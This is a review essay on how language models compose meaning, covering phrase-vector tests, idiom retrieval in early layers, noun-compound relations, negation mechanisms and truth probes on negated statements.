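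Yu and Ettinger also trained a small neural network to recognise paraphrases from pairs of phrase vectors. It was very accurate on ordinary pairs. They then built 11,770 pairs in which the two phrases always shared half their words. For example, "communication infrastructure" was paired with "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and with "data infrastructure" as a non-paraphrase. Accuracy on these pairs fell to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and reached only about 60% when the phrases appeared in sentences.

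They conclude that the vectors mostly reflect individual words, with little sign of composed meaning. But missing composition can't fully explain such a poor result. In the infrastructure example, a classifier could rely on "communication" being closer to "telecommunications" than to "data", without using the shared word. A classifier near chance evidently made little use of word similarities either. It may have been too simple, or had too few examples, to learn how to compare two phrases.

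The encoders did well on a third test, which checked whether the vector for a phrase reflects the right sense of its verb. The vector for "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and the reverse should hold for "color ran". But "horse" alone suggests "gallop", so a model could pass without working out what "ran" means. BERT and DistilBERT also passed when the researchers used only the vector for "ran", which must have received information about the horse through attention. This does not show whether the model had selected a sense of the verb or only copied some information about "horse" into the verb's vector. The test had only four sets of items.

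### One rule for 823,000 phrases

Liu and Neubig fitted and tested their composition functions on 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with their grammatical structure marked. They used that structure to divide each phrase in two. All the vectors came from the last layer of the models, which were GPT-2 and three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa). They represented a phrase either by the average of its tokens or by one token. This was the last token for GPT-2 and, for the encoders, a special token at the start of the text that often serves as a summary of it.

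An affine map predicted held-out phrases best in most set-ups, usually better than a small neural network. For BERT's summary token, it took this form:

r(green eggs and ham) ≈ 12 r(green eggs) + 20 r(and ham) + β

The right-hand part also had more weight than the left in the other models, though the ratio varied. The size of the weights means little by itself, because cosine distance ignores vector length.

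Liu and Neubig do not explain why the right part has more weight. One possible reason is that they split longer phrases into a short left part and a long right part. They split "of the cloth bandoleers that marked the upper part of his body", for example, into "of" and everything after it. The right part then contains most of the words and probably most of the meaning.

Length also affects how impressive the good predictions are. If context changed nothing, the average for a phrase with parts of n₁ and n₂ tokens would be

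r(ab) = (n₁ r(a) + n₂ r(b)) / (n₁ + n₂).

Without context, the average of a phrase's token vectors is a weighted sum of its parts' averages, so a rule that predicts the phrase's vector from those of its parts would fit well even if the model composed nothing. Context makes the equality inexact, but perhaps less so for long phrases, because most of their words keep the same neighbours when the phrase is split. Liu and Neubig did find that longer phrases were easier to predict when they used averages. They found no consistent trend with the summary token, so it is a better test of composition.

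Names were usually harder to predict than other phrases, but some were harder than others. In RoBERTa's summary vectors, "Alexander Hamilton" was one of the least predictable names and "Dr. Volgelstein" one of the most, perhaps because a title and a surname combine in a regular way. But these examples come from the only set-up in which names were not harder to predict overall. The summary vectors were also hard to predict for phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the cow", even though these are among the most clearly compositional phrases. A low predictability score therefore does not reliably indicate that a phrase's meaning differs from what its parts would suggest.

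### Comparing the models with human ratings

To test this directly, Liu and Neubig had three people rate 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). In earlier collections, the more compositional phrases also tended to be more frequent, so a model could appear to match human judgments when it was only sensitive to frequency. To avoid this, Liu and Neubig matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town".

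Each phrase's score is the similarity between its actual vector and the one the affine map predicted. If the models treated idioms as people do, idioms should have both low scores and low ratings. The table shows the rank correlation between scores and ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Summary token (last token for GPT-2) | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|
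| BERT | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| DeBERTa | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Only the three correlations above 0.1 are clearly different from zero. The paper also marks GPT-2's 0.01 as statistically significant, but that is too small to be significant with about 1,000 phrases, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong.

The models also did poorly when they only had to tell an idiom from its matched phrase. The best set-up, RoBERTa's summary token, gave the idiom the lower score in 60% of pairs, while BERT's did so in 46%; chance is 50%. In another test, people judged which part of a phrase contributed more to its meaning, and the researchers checked whether the phrase's vector was closer to that part. It was in 44% to 53% of cases. For example, RoBERTa's average vector for "noble gas" was closer to "noble", though a noble gas is a kind of gas.

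These results are good evidence that this score doesn't measure what people mean by compositional, but weaker evidence that the models fail to recognise idioms. The phrases appeared without a sentence, and many idioms also have a sensible literal reading. A vector that represented both readings could still be close to the prediction. Researchers have to test specifically for the figurative meaning to find out whether the vector represents it too.

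### Where a model retrieves an idiom's meaning

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how models interpret 245 idioms that also make sense literally. Each idiom appears in an unfinished sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the model continues with "old" or "sick", it has probably interpreted the idiom figuratively, while "angry" or "mad" suggests a literal interpretation.

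To find suitable continuations, they gave a larger Llama model two paraphrases, "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". They selected the 20 tokens that most favoured the first paraphrase and the 20 that most favoured the second. A sentence's figurative score F is the total probability of the first set, and its literal score L is that of the second.

Their main model was Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from zero. At the idiom's tokens, they replaced the output of attention or the MLP in one layer with its average over all the idiom sentences. Replacing it in layers 0 to 3 generally lowered F and raised L. The largest gap for attention was in layer 1, where F fell by 0.30 and L rose by 0.16. From layer 4 onwards, the replacements had little effect. Layer 1 mattered less for the two paraphrases, so a general need for early processing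 doesn't fully explain its effect on idioms. The researchers found the same early pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models.

Oh and colleagues conclude that early attention gathers the idiom's words and that early MLPs turn them into the figurative meaning while suppressing the literal one. The evidence that the figurative meaning is retrieved is better than the evidence that the literal one is suppressed. If removing a component makes "old" and "sick" less likely, other words must become more likely, because probabilities add up to one. "Angry" could therefore gain probability even if the component never acted on the literal meaning.

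The researchers also tested whether the early components are enough to introduce a figurative meaning. They copied the outputs of early MLPs and 20 selected attention heads from the idiom sentence into the run on its literal paraphrase. F rose by 0.17 on average and L fell by 0.29, while copying random components changed both by less than 0.01. But the standard deviation for F was 0.49, nearly three times the average change, so the effect must have varied greatly between idioms and may have been absent or reversed for many of them.

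The comparison with random components also did not match heads by layer. Of the 20 selected heads, 19 were in layers 0 to 4, but 14 of the 20 random heads were in later layers, where Oh and colleagues had already found that changes at the idiom's tokens hardly matter. Random heads from the same early layers would be a fairer control. Without that control, the experiment shows that early components can introduce the figurative meaning, but not that the selected heads specialise in idioms.

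### What happens to the literal meaning

After the idiom, the figurative and literal meanings influence the prediction through partly different routes. Oh and colleagues first examined the hidden state at "because", the token that follows the idiom, and found that from about layer 4 it resembled the figurative paraphrases more than the literal ones. Replacing it with the state from the figurative paraphrase raised F by up to 0.17, while using the state from the literal paraphrase raised L by up to 0.13 and lowered F by up to 0.10. The state at "because" therefore affects which meaning the model uses.

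Oh and colleagues then changed the idiom's own tokens while restoring the original information at "because", so any remaining effect had to reach the prediction by another route. Replacing the idiom with its figurative paraphrase lowered L by up to 0.25, whereas replacing it with its literal paraphrase lowered F by only 0.10. The route that bypasses "because" therefore seems to carry mainly the literal meaning. They call this route direct, but the words "he" and "was", which come between "because" and the final "so", could have passed on some of the information.

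An earlier sentence can change the balance between the two meanings. For example, "His breath rattled after every step" favors the figurative meaning, and "The vending machine ate his coins" favors the literal one. Removing an early MLP's contribution lowered F by up to 0.62 after a figurative context but by at most 0.33 after a literal one, so the model still seemed to retrieve some, but less, of the figurative meaning after a literal context. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then helped the literal meaning, since removing its contribution raised F and lowered L. The researchers excluded idioms for which the context failed to move the probabilities in the right direction, so these results describe only cases where the model used the context correctly.

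Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, found a similar sequence in Google's Gemma 2 2B by a different method. He compared the hidden state at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with the one at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4, their cosine similarity was about 0.6, while the similarity to "easy" for near-copies such as "That was a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45. He then replaced connections in the model's run on the idiom with those from its runs on the near-copies, one at a time, and recorded which ones affected the similarity to "easy".

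Most of the important attention between the idiom's words was in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this happened at the last token. For six of the eight idioms tested, replacing the connections of one attention head in layer 2 lowered the cosine by 0.09 to 0.20.

The attention head that Gomes tested works on several idioms, but it seems to match particular words with each other rather than detect idioms in general. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and a larger dot product means more attention. The query from "bucket" had a dot product of 72 with the key from "kicked", but only 10 with the key from "missed", which belongs to "missed the boat". The query from "boat" had a dot product of 70 with the key from "missed" and 18 with the key from "kicked".

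However, "buckets" and "pail" had an average dot product of 66 with "kicked", almost as high as "bucket". The head would attend to "kicked" nearly as much in "kicked the pail" as in the idiom, so something else must help the model distinguish the two phrases. An MLP could do this, since it receives both the information from "kicked" and the vector of the last word, but Gomes focused on connections between tokens and did not trace the processing at individual tokens.

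### "Kick the bucket" by lookup and by composition

In "He would kick the bucket because he was so", a left-to-right model can retrieve the idiom only once it reaches "bucket".

On the lookup route, attention in the first layers brings information about "kick" to the position of "bucket". Given this combination, the MLPs add a vector related to dying, a link the model must have learned in training. On the composition route, the model combines the meanings of "kick" and "bucket" as it would those of "kick" and "container". Later tokens can still attend to both words to do this after the figurative meaning has appeared. At the final "so", the lookup route makes "old" more likely, while the composition route makes "angry" more likely.

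The two routes can operate together because the residual stream adds new information to what is already there. This also suggests why a composition score can miss an idiom. In an invented example, the first number in a vector represents a physical kick and the second represents death. A composition function predicts (4, 0) for "kick the bucket". Lookup adds (0, 3), so the actual vector is (4, 3). The cosine between the predicted and actual vectors is 4/5, a distance of 0.2. After a sentence about a vending machine, lookup might add only (0, 1), and the distance would be 0.03.

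If ordinary phrases also differed from their predicted vectors by about 0.2 because of their length or grammatical form, the score could not pick out the idiom, even though the idiom's vector clearly represents death. Subtracting the predicted vector from the actual one would be more informative. The remainder is (0, 3), which a researcher could compare with the vector for "die". Testing Liu and Neubig's 1,001 phrases this way might give results closer to the human ratings.

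### The unstated relation in a noun compound

Noun compounds test composition differently because the words do not state how they are related. A gas lamp uses gas, but a cabin lamp is in a cabin. To understand "gas lamp", a model has to infer how the nouns are related as well as combine them.

In *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) tested four decoders and RoBERTa. Their first set contained 300 compounds in groups of five. Each group had a target, such as "gas lamp", and four variations that shared one of its nouns. "Battery lamp" has the same relation between its nouns as the target, but "cabin lamp" has a different one. They used a correlation to measure whether compounds with the same relation had more similar vectors.

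Because decoders process text from left to right, the researchers added a word such as "and" after each compound and also examined that word's hidden state. The table gives the highest correlation across layers for each of three positions.

| Model | First noun | Second noun | Following word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Phi-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
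| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

At the first noun, the model hasn't yet received the second, so any correlation there must come from the first noun and what usually follows it. "Mountain", for example, often indicates a location, as in "mountain cabin". The correlations rise at the second noun and the word after it, as expected if the model combines the two nouns. But they are all low, and in the last layer, where the hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token, they fall to 0.08 or less at the word after the compound.

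To distinguish the effect of combining the nouns from that of word associations, Kendrick and colleagues also presented the nouns in separate sentences. They replaced "It is a mountain stream" with "It is a mountain" and "It is a stream", then averaged the two resulting vectors. The correlations were consistently higher when the nouns appeared together, and in Llama the difference was statistically significant in almost every layer. This is good evidence that processing the nouns together adds information about the relation between them.

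A second experiment used 60 compounds with more detailed labels. For each compound, 34 people had judged which of 18 relations were appropriate, such as "the second noun uses the first" or "the second noun is made of the first". Their answers give each compound a vector of 18 numbers. The vectors for "gas lamp" and "propane stove" are similar, but the one for "rain drops" is quite different.

The researchers left out two compounds at a time and trained a linear regression on the other 58 to predict the relation vectors from the model's hidden states. If y₁ and y₂ are the true relation vectors of the two left-out compounds, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the predictions, a test succeeds when

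dist(ŷ₁, y₁) + dist(ŷ₂, y₂) < dist(ŷ₁, y₂) + dist(ŷ₂, y₁).

The predictions have to fit the right compounds better than they would if swapped. Guessing would succeed half the time. The 60 compounds form 1,770 pairs.

The predictions were clearly better for GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model when the nouns had appeared together. For Phi-1 and Llama, Kendrick and colleagues report little difference and conclude that these models had learned which relations go with particular words, but their graph marks the difference as statistically significant in many layers of both models. These tests are hard to interpret because the 1,770 pairs all come from the same 60 compounds and are therefore far from independent.

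Llama thus seems to combine the nouns in the first experiment, but combining them is hardly necessary in the second. Both results can be correct, because a regression can learn that "gas" often goes with the relation "uses" and "stables" with the relation "for", and can predict the relation fairly well by adding the two clues. The first experiment compared vectors without training anything, so it could not learn such clues. A good result with separate nouns shows only that a probe doesn't need a composed vector for these compounds, and the model may still produce one.

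A model may also recall the meaning of a familiar compound such as "rain drops", which it has probably encountered many times. New compounds would be a better test, but the evidence on them is old. In 2023, Coil and Shwartz tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) reports that GPT-3 correctly interpreted "chocolate crocodile" as a chocolate shaped like a crocodile. Kendrick and colleagues instead emphasise that, in the same work, GPT-3 did well on known compounds but struggled with new ones. This suggests that GPT-3 relied partly on memory, but it is weak evidence about models released since.

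### Adding concepts and modifiers

Addition can also be tested on combinations of concepts that are larger than a phrase. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, used 2,458 sentences from dialogues with a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four concepts. A request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark has the labels location, theatre name and genre. The researchers assumed that each concept has one vector, and that adding them gives the vector of the sentence:

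r(sentence) ≈ x(location) + x(theatre name) + x(genre)

The researchers averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts. They then left out one combination at a time, fitted the concept vectors on the other 89, and predicted the average vector of the one left out. They compared the results with a baseline that used shuffled labels.

| Model | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Right combination in the nearest five |
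|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% |

With shuffled labels, the right combination was among the nearest five only 4% to 5% of the time, so addition does recover information about combinations that were not used to fit it. But the task is easier than composing a phrase. Averaging many sentences removes much of what is particular to each, and the labels record that a sentence mentions a location but not how the location relates to anything else. "A train from Newark to Boston" and "a train from Boston to Newark" could have the same labels.

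A high cosine is again misleading without a baseline, since Llama-2-7B had the highest cosine with real labels but found the right combination least often. The same problem affects Guo and colleagues' comparison of layers. In SBERT, an encoder trained to produce sentence vectors, compositionality declined modestly between layer 5 and the last layer, though they describe the drop as abrupt. The cosine fell from 0.94 to 0.78 with real labels, but it fell even further with shuffled labels, from 0.83 to 0.49. Dividing the distance for real labels by the distance for shuffled ones, much as Liu and Neubig did with random phrases, gives 0.34 in layer 5 and 0.44 in the last layer (lower is better). The share of right combinations in the nearest five fell only from 62% to 59%.

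Adding fixed vectors is a particularly doubtful model of adjectives, because it makes each adjective contribute the same thing to every noun. In 2010, Baroni and Zamparelli proposed a more flexible rule in which a noun is a vector and an adjective is a matrix that transforms it:

r(brown cow) ≈ M(brown) r(cow)

Under this rule, an adjective's effect can depend on the noun. This matters for adjectives like "former", since a former president is no longer a president. Carvalho and colleagues developed tests of whether language models treat modifiers the way theories of meaning predict. According to *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, the models followed some of the predictions, but inconsistently, especially with adjectives like "former".

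### Which older findings have newer tests

The work on noun compounds comes closest to a direct retest. In 2024, Ormerod and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa represent the relation between the nouns in a compound. Kendrick and colleagues adapted the same method for decoders and found that they represent it too. For idioms, Oh and colleagues tested four decoders and Gomes tested a fifth. Both studies agree with earlier work that placed idiom retrieval in the first layers.

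None of these studies retests the word-order finding in this way. Kendrick and colleagues write that their results contradict Ettinger's earlier conclusion that two-word phrase vectors do not reflect composed meaning. But they measured whether vectors reflect a relation, not whether the vectors for "law school" and "school law" differ as much as people think the phrases do. RoBERTa, which Yu and Ettinger had also tested, passed the compound test too, so the change of test may explain more of the difference in results than the change of model. The correlations are also similar in size, peaking at 0.21 for the four decoders and just under 0.3 for Yu and Ettinger's encoders on swapped pairs.

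Guo and colleagues' test of addition in Llama-2-7B is only partly comparable to Liu and Neubig's work, because it used whole sentences and no human ratings of compositionality. None of these studies checked whether newer decoders agree better with people about the 1,001 idioms and matched phrases. All the decoders are also small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the newest date from early 2025.

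## How models build the meaning of "not X"

Negation is a hard test of composition because a model can't get the meaning of "not X" just by adding up what each word promotes. Adding could partly work for "brown cow", where each word suggests something by itself, and it helps with many factual questions. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" promotes words related to Rome, "country" promotes the names of countries, and "Italy" gets support from both. But after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "amphibian" promotes "frog", which is wrong, and "not" doesn't promote any animal, because it can go before almost any description. To answer correctly, a model has to change what "amphibian" contributes.

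### Suppression or construction

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses about how models process a phrase such as "not an amphibian" when it describes an animal. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians, which doesn't require a vector for the whole negated phrase. Under the construction hypothesis, the model first builds a vector for "not an amphibian", which together with "animal" promotes answers such as "dog". For "not gas", suppression would lower the scores of words such as "helium", while construction would raise the scores of words such as "solid".

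To test the hypotheses, the researchers wrote 81 questions about subjects such as animals, countries and software, and used GPT-4 to double the number to 162. They put each question into four templates, including "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians" and "What is an animal that is not an amphibian? It is". Each of the 648 negated prompts has a positive counterpart, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". The two versions have different answers, in this case "dog" for the negated prompt and "frog" for the positive one. The researchers tested six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each, and did most of the detailed analysis on Llama-3.1-8B.

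### From "not" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues first looked for information about "not" at the last token of the phrase it negates, such as "amphibian". By layer 4, a linear classifier could use that token's vector to tell negated prompts from positive ones almost perfectly, so attention must have moved information about "not" to that position. This doesn't show that the model has combined "not" with "amphibian", because the result would be the same if the vector contained information about each word separately.

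They then looked for the attention layers that carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. In a few neighbouring layers at a time, they blocked the final position from attending to anything except itself and the first token, a marker with no useful content. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when the blocked layers were around layer 14. Replacing attention outputs at about the same depth with those from the positive prompt also reversed many correct answers.

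To see what those layers contribute, the researchers read their attention outputs with the logit lens. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the ten most promoted tokens in each layer from 10 to 18. In more than 80% of the examples, it found a token related to the negated phrase in at least one layer. In more than 30%, it found suppressed tokens related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "Europe". Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model uses both mechanisms but relies more on construction.

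Finally, they used sparse autoencoders to split the outputs of later MLPs into features and trace how those MLPs turn this signal into an answer. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

### Is construction really the main mechanism?

The 80% and 30% figures are a poor way to compare the two mechanisms. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so the labelling model had more chances to find evidence of construction. It also had up to 90 promoted tokens to choose from in each example. Its instructions were generous, giving "commercial" and "Remaining" as possible evidence for "not biodegradable".

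A more serious problem is that the counts cover only negated prompts. "Solid" and "gas" often occur together, so attention might also promote "solid" after a prompt about things that are gases. Labelling the outputs for prompts with and without "not", without telling the labelling model which was which, would show how much of the 80% depends on "not".

The evidence that attention near layer 14 matters is better, since two interventions both support it. But blocking that attention would remove both suppression and construction, so it can't show which contributes more. It would help to remove only the part of the output that promotes "solid" and see whether the answer changes.

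The last step, from attention to the answer, has the least support. The researchers inspected about 20 examples by hand, with about 50 features each. They found interpretable features that promote suitable words in only 8 of the examples. In the others, either the features made no sense or the sparse autoencoder missed what mattered.

The study also covers only explicit markers such as "not" and "cannot", so its results may not carry over to words such as "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not".

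### Sensitive to "not", but often wrong

The models usually got the positive prompts right but did little better than chance on the negated ones, with completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Even so, "not" nearly always moved their scores in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the gap between the two candidate answers:

gap = score of "dog" − score of "frog"

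A pair of prompts counts as sensitive if the gap is larger after the negated prompt than after the positive one. Suppose "dog" scores 4 and "frog" scores 10 after the positive prompt, and they score 6 and 8 after the negated one. The gap, "dog" minus "frog", rises from −6 to −2, so the pair counts as sensitive even though "frog" still scores higher.

| Model | Positive prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | Sensitive pairs | Negated prompts correct with late attention disabled |
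|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

A model could count as sensitive to "not" even if the word only made it less certain. Its scores would then move closer together, and most gaps would rise because they start far below zero. The researchers checked their measure against randomly chosen answer tokens, but that check doesn't rule out this explanation, because random tokens don't start with such a large gap.

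Uncertainty alone cannot make a gap positive, however. Llama-3.1 preferred the "dog" type of answer after 4.8% of the positive prompts and 50.5% of the negated ones, so its preference must have reversed in at least 45.7% of the pairs. The evidence that the model uses negation is therefore good for nearly half the pairs and much weaker for the rest.

Zhou and colleagues blame the wrong answers on "shortcut" attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt contains "not". When they disabled attention from layer 17 of Llama-3.1 onwards, except to the current and first tokens, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other five models also improved. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts, which somewhat inflates the results.

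This is good evidence that late attention causes some of the errors, but it can't be the only cause, since about two thirds of Llama-3.1's errors remained. Checkpoints from OLMo-2's training suggest that the bias develops early. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell steeply, whereas guessing would have kept it near 50%. It then rose again and levelled off.

### When models repeat the excluded answer

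Those six models were all base models, but newer models with further training still make similar mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions, for example turning "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 52% of cases. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, and among six open models it ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B.

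These rates probably exaggerate how often models misread ordinary negation. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the question as a mistake. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but deliberately did not require them to sound natural.

Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although identifying the answer should make it easier to exclude. They also tended to give one answer to negated questions more often than others, and were especially likely to fail when that was the answer they had to avoid.

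Yoon and colleagues traced the causes mainly in Gemma 3 12B. Information about "not" first reaches the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and then arrives at the final position in the middle layers. Some attention heads then attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid", while others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category. Certain MLP units also promote an alternative such as "Paris", and they tend to promote similar alternatives whatever the original answer was.

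The same changes occurred when the model failed, but they were weaker. In successful cases, one head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%, but in failures it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the changes in the selected MLP units corrected about 41% of the failures.

Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to later attention overriding a working mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak from the start. Both explanations can be true, because an answer depends on the balance between what supports it and what opposes it. Either reducing the support for a wrong answer or strengthening the opposition to it would help.

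The two studies' accounts of how models find the right answer are harder to reconcile. In the newer study, the model seems to suppress "Madrid" and fall back on a stock city, without building a meaning for "not the capital of Spain". But almost any city is a correct answer to that question, so the model doesn't need a more specific meaning. A stock answer would not work as well for "not a gas" or "not in Asia", where the negated phrase determines which answers are possible. The newer study is therefore weak evidence against the idea that models build a meaning for the negated phrase on the older study's prompts. Running both analyses on the same prompts would allow a fair comparison.

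Mistakes with negation also affect advice. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested 23 commercial and open models on 14 ethical scenarios. Some models endorsed an action 80% to 97% of the time even when asked whether someone should not do it. These models may be ignoring "not", or they may tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) separates these explanations by checking whether a model's position changes too little or too much when "not" is added to the question. An evaluator who sees only one version of a question can't tell which explanation is right.

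### Carrying "not" along

Models are much better at negation when they only have to reproduce it from another sentence. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* that six open models almost always preserved negation when translating between English and French, Vietnamese or Chinese.

To control negation directly, they then subtracted the average hidden state for sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" from the average for their negated versions. In Gemma-3-4B, adding this difference while the model translated a positive English sentence produced a negated translation 98% of the time. Subtracting it from a negated sentence removed the negation 88% of the time. Random directions usually had no effect. The direction computed from English sentences also worked on sentences in the other languages, though less reliably in some models.

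If subtracting one fixed vector can restore the positive meaning, "not" must still be partly separate from the phrase it negates in the layers where the researchers intervened. That fits the early stage that Zhou and colleagues found, in which information about "not" reaches the position of the phrase. The subtraction result doesn't show what happens after that stage, and translation never requires inferring that something may be a solid if it is not a gas.

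The direction seems to represent more than the word. In 44 cases, the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence with an English antonym or a negative prefix, such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2% of them, for example from "unwilling to participate" to "want to participate". However, the Chinese originals all contained an explicit negation marker, so this does not show that the direction would work on an English sentence containing "unwilling".

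Drawing conclusions from negated sentences requires more than carrying "not" along, but still not a full meaning for "not X". Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, represent the task as multiplication. Let p be +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negated one, and let m be 1 if an assumption and a claim describe the same event and 0 if they do not. Then

relation = m × p(assumption) × p(claim).

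A result of +1 means the claim is true, −1 means it is false, and 0 means neither follows. If John did not visit a place, the claim that he visited it gets 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1. The claim that he did not visit it gets +1, and a claim about some other place gets 0.

Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini mostly followed this rule. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a part of the hidden state that represents whether the claim is negated. When they swapped this part between two runs, the answer changed as the rule predicts in at least 88.1% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 77.0% for Phi-4 Mini, even on the hardest control. Doan and colleagues note that a successful swap may work by activating an alternative pathway in the model, which makes these results less conclusive. The rule does not describe all models of this size. Of the seven tested, four got fewer than 60% right when the assumption and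 the claim described different events.

### Truth probes on negated statements

Safety researchers have long wanted a probe that shows whether a model represents a statement as true, because it might reveal when the model is lying. Negation was an early obstacle. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), such probes could fail even when their training data included negated statements. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), however, found that training on statements together with their opposites improved generalization.

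In 2024, Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation based on two directions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows how to calculate them. Let t_A be the average hidden state for true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. Apart from their lengths, the two directions are

t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2.

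The general direction, t_G, points from false to true whether or not a statement is negated. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", t_P therefore indicates whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the statement contains "not".

This explains how a probe can become not just useless but systematically wrong. If a probe uses t_A as its direction, the difference between its average scores for true and false negated statements is

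t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

When t_P is longer than t_G, the result is negative, and the probe gives higher scores to false negated statements than to true ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found both outcomes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on affirmative statements was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it worked on both kinds. The balance between the two directions changed over the same range. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and t_G dominated later. The two-direction picture therefore applies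 to a stage of processing rather than to the model as a whole.

Poulis and colleagues suggest that the early probes pick up surface features, but a model needs to know some geography to represent that Paris and France belong together. It seems more likely that the early layers retrieve the fact and the model later combines it with "not". This timing is roughly consistent with the base version of the same model, where the important attention occurs near layer 14.

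The middle-layer result is some of the best evidence that models compose negation. An affirmative statement is true when the city and country match, and a negated one is true when they don't. No weighted sum of "matches" and "contains not" can express that rule, so if a single direction ranks both kinds of statement correctly, the model must have combined the two features. *Social Priors* (2026) reports such a direction in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with an AUC of 1.0 on affirmative statements and 1.0 on negated ones, measured separately.

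*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. The newest follow-up, Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026), supports this for two models that differ only in their training. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had learned to follow instructions and answer questions. He used d′ to measure how well their answers separated true negated statements from false ones. In this test, d′ is 0 at chance, 4.54 at best, and negative if a model judges false statements true more often than true ones.

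The OLMo 2 base model scored only 0.80, and the Apertus base model scored −0.88. Post-training raised these scores to 3.10 and 4.54. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B were already perfect, so not all base models answer negated statements poorly. Yet probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly, or almost perfectly, in all six models before and after post-training.

Laubrock concludes that the weaker base models represent the combination of fact and negation but do not use it in their answers. The probes do not establish this, because he trained and tested them only on negated statements. In those statements, "true" always means that the city and country do not match. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting whether they match and reversing the answer, even if the model had never combined the fact with "not".

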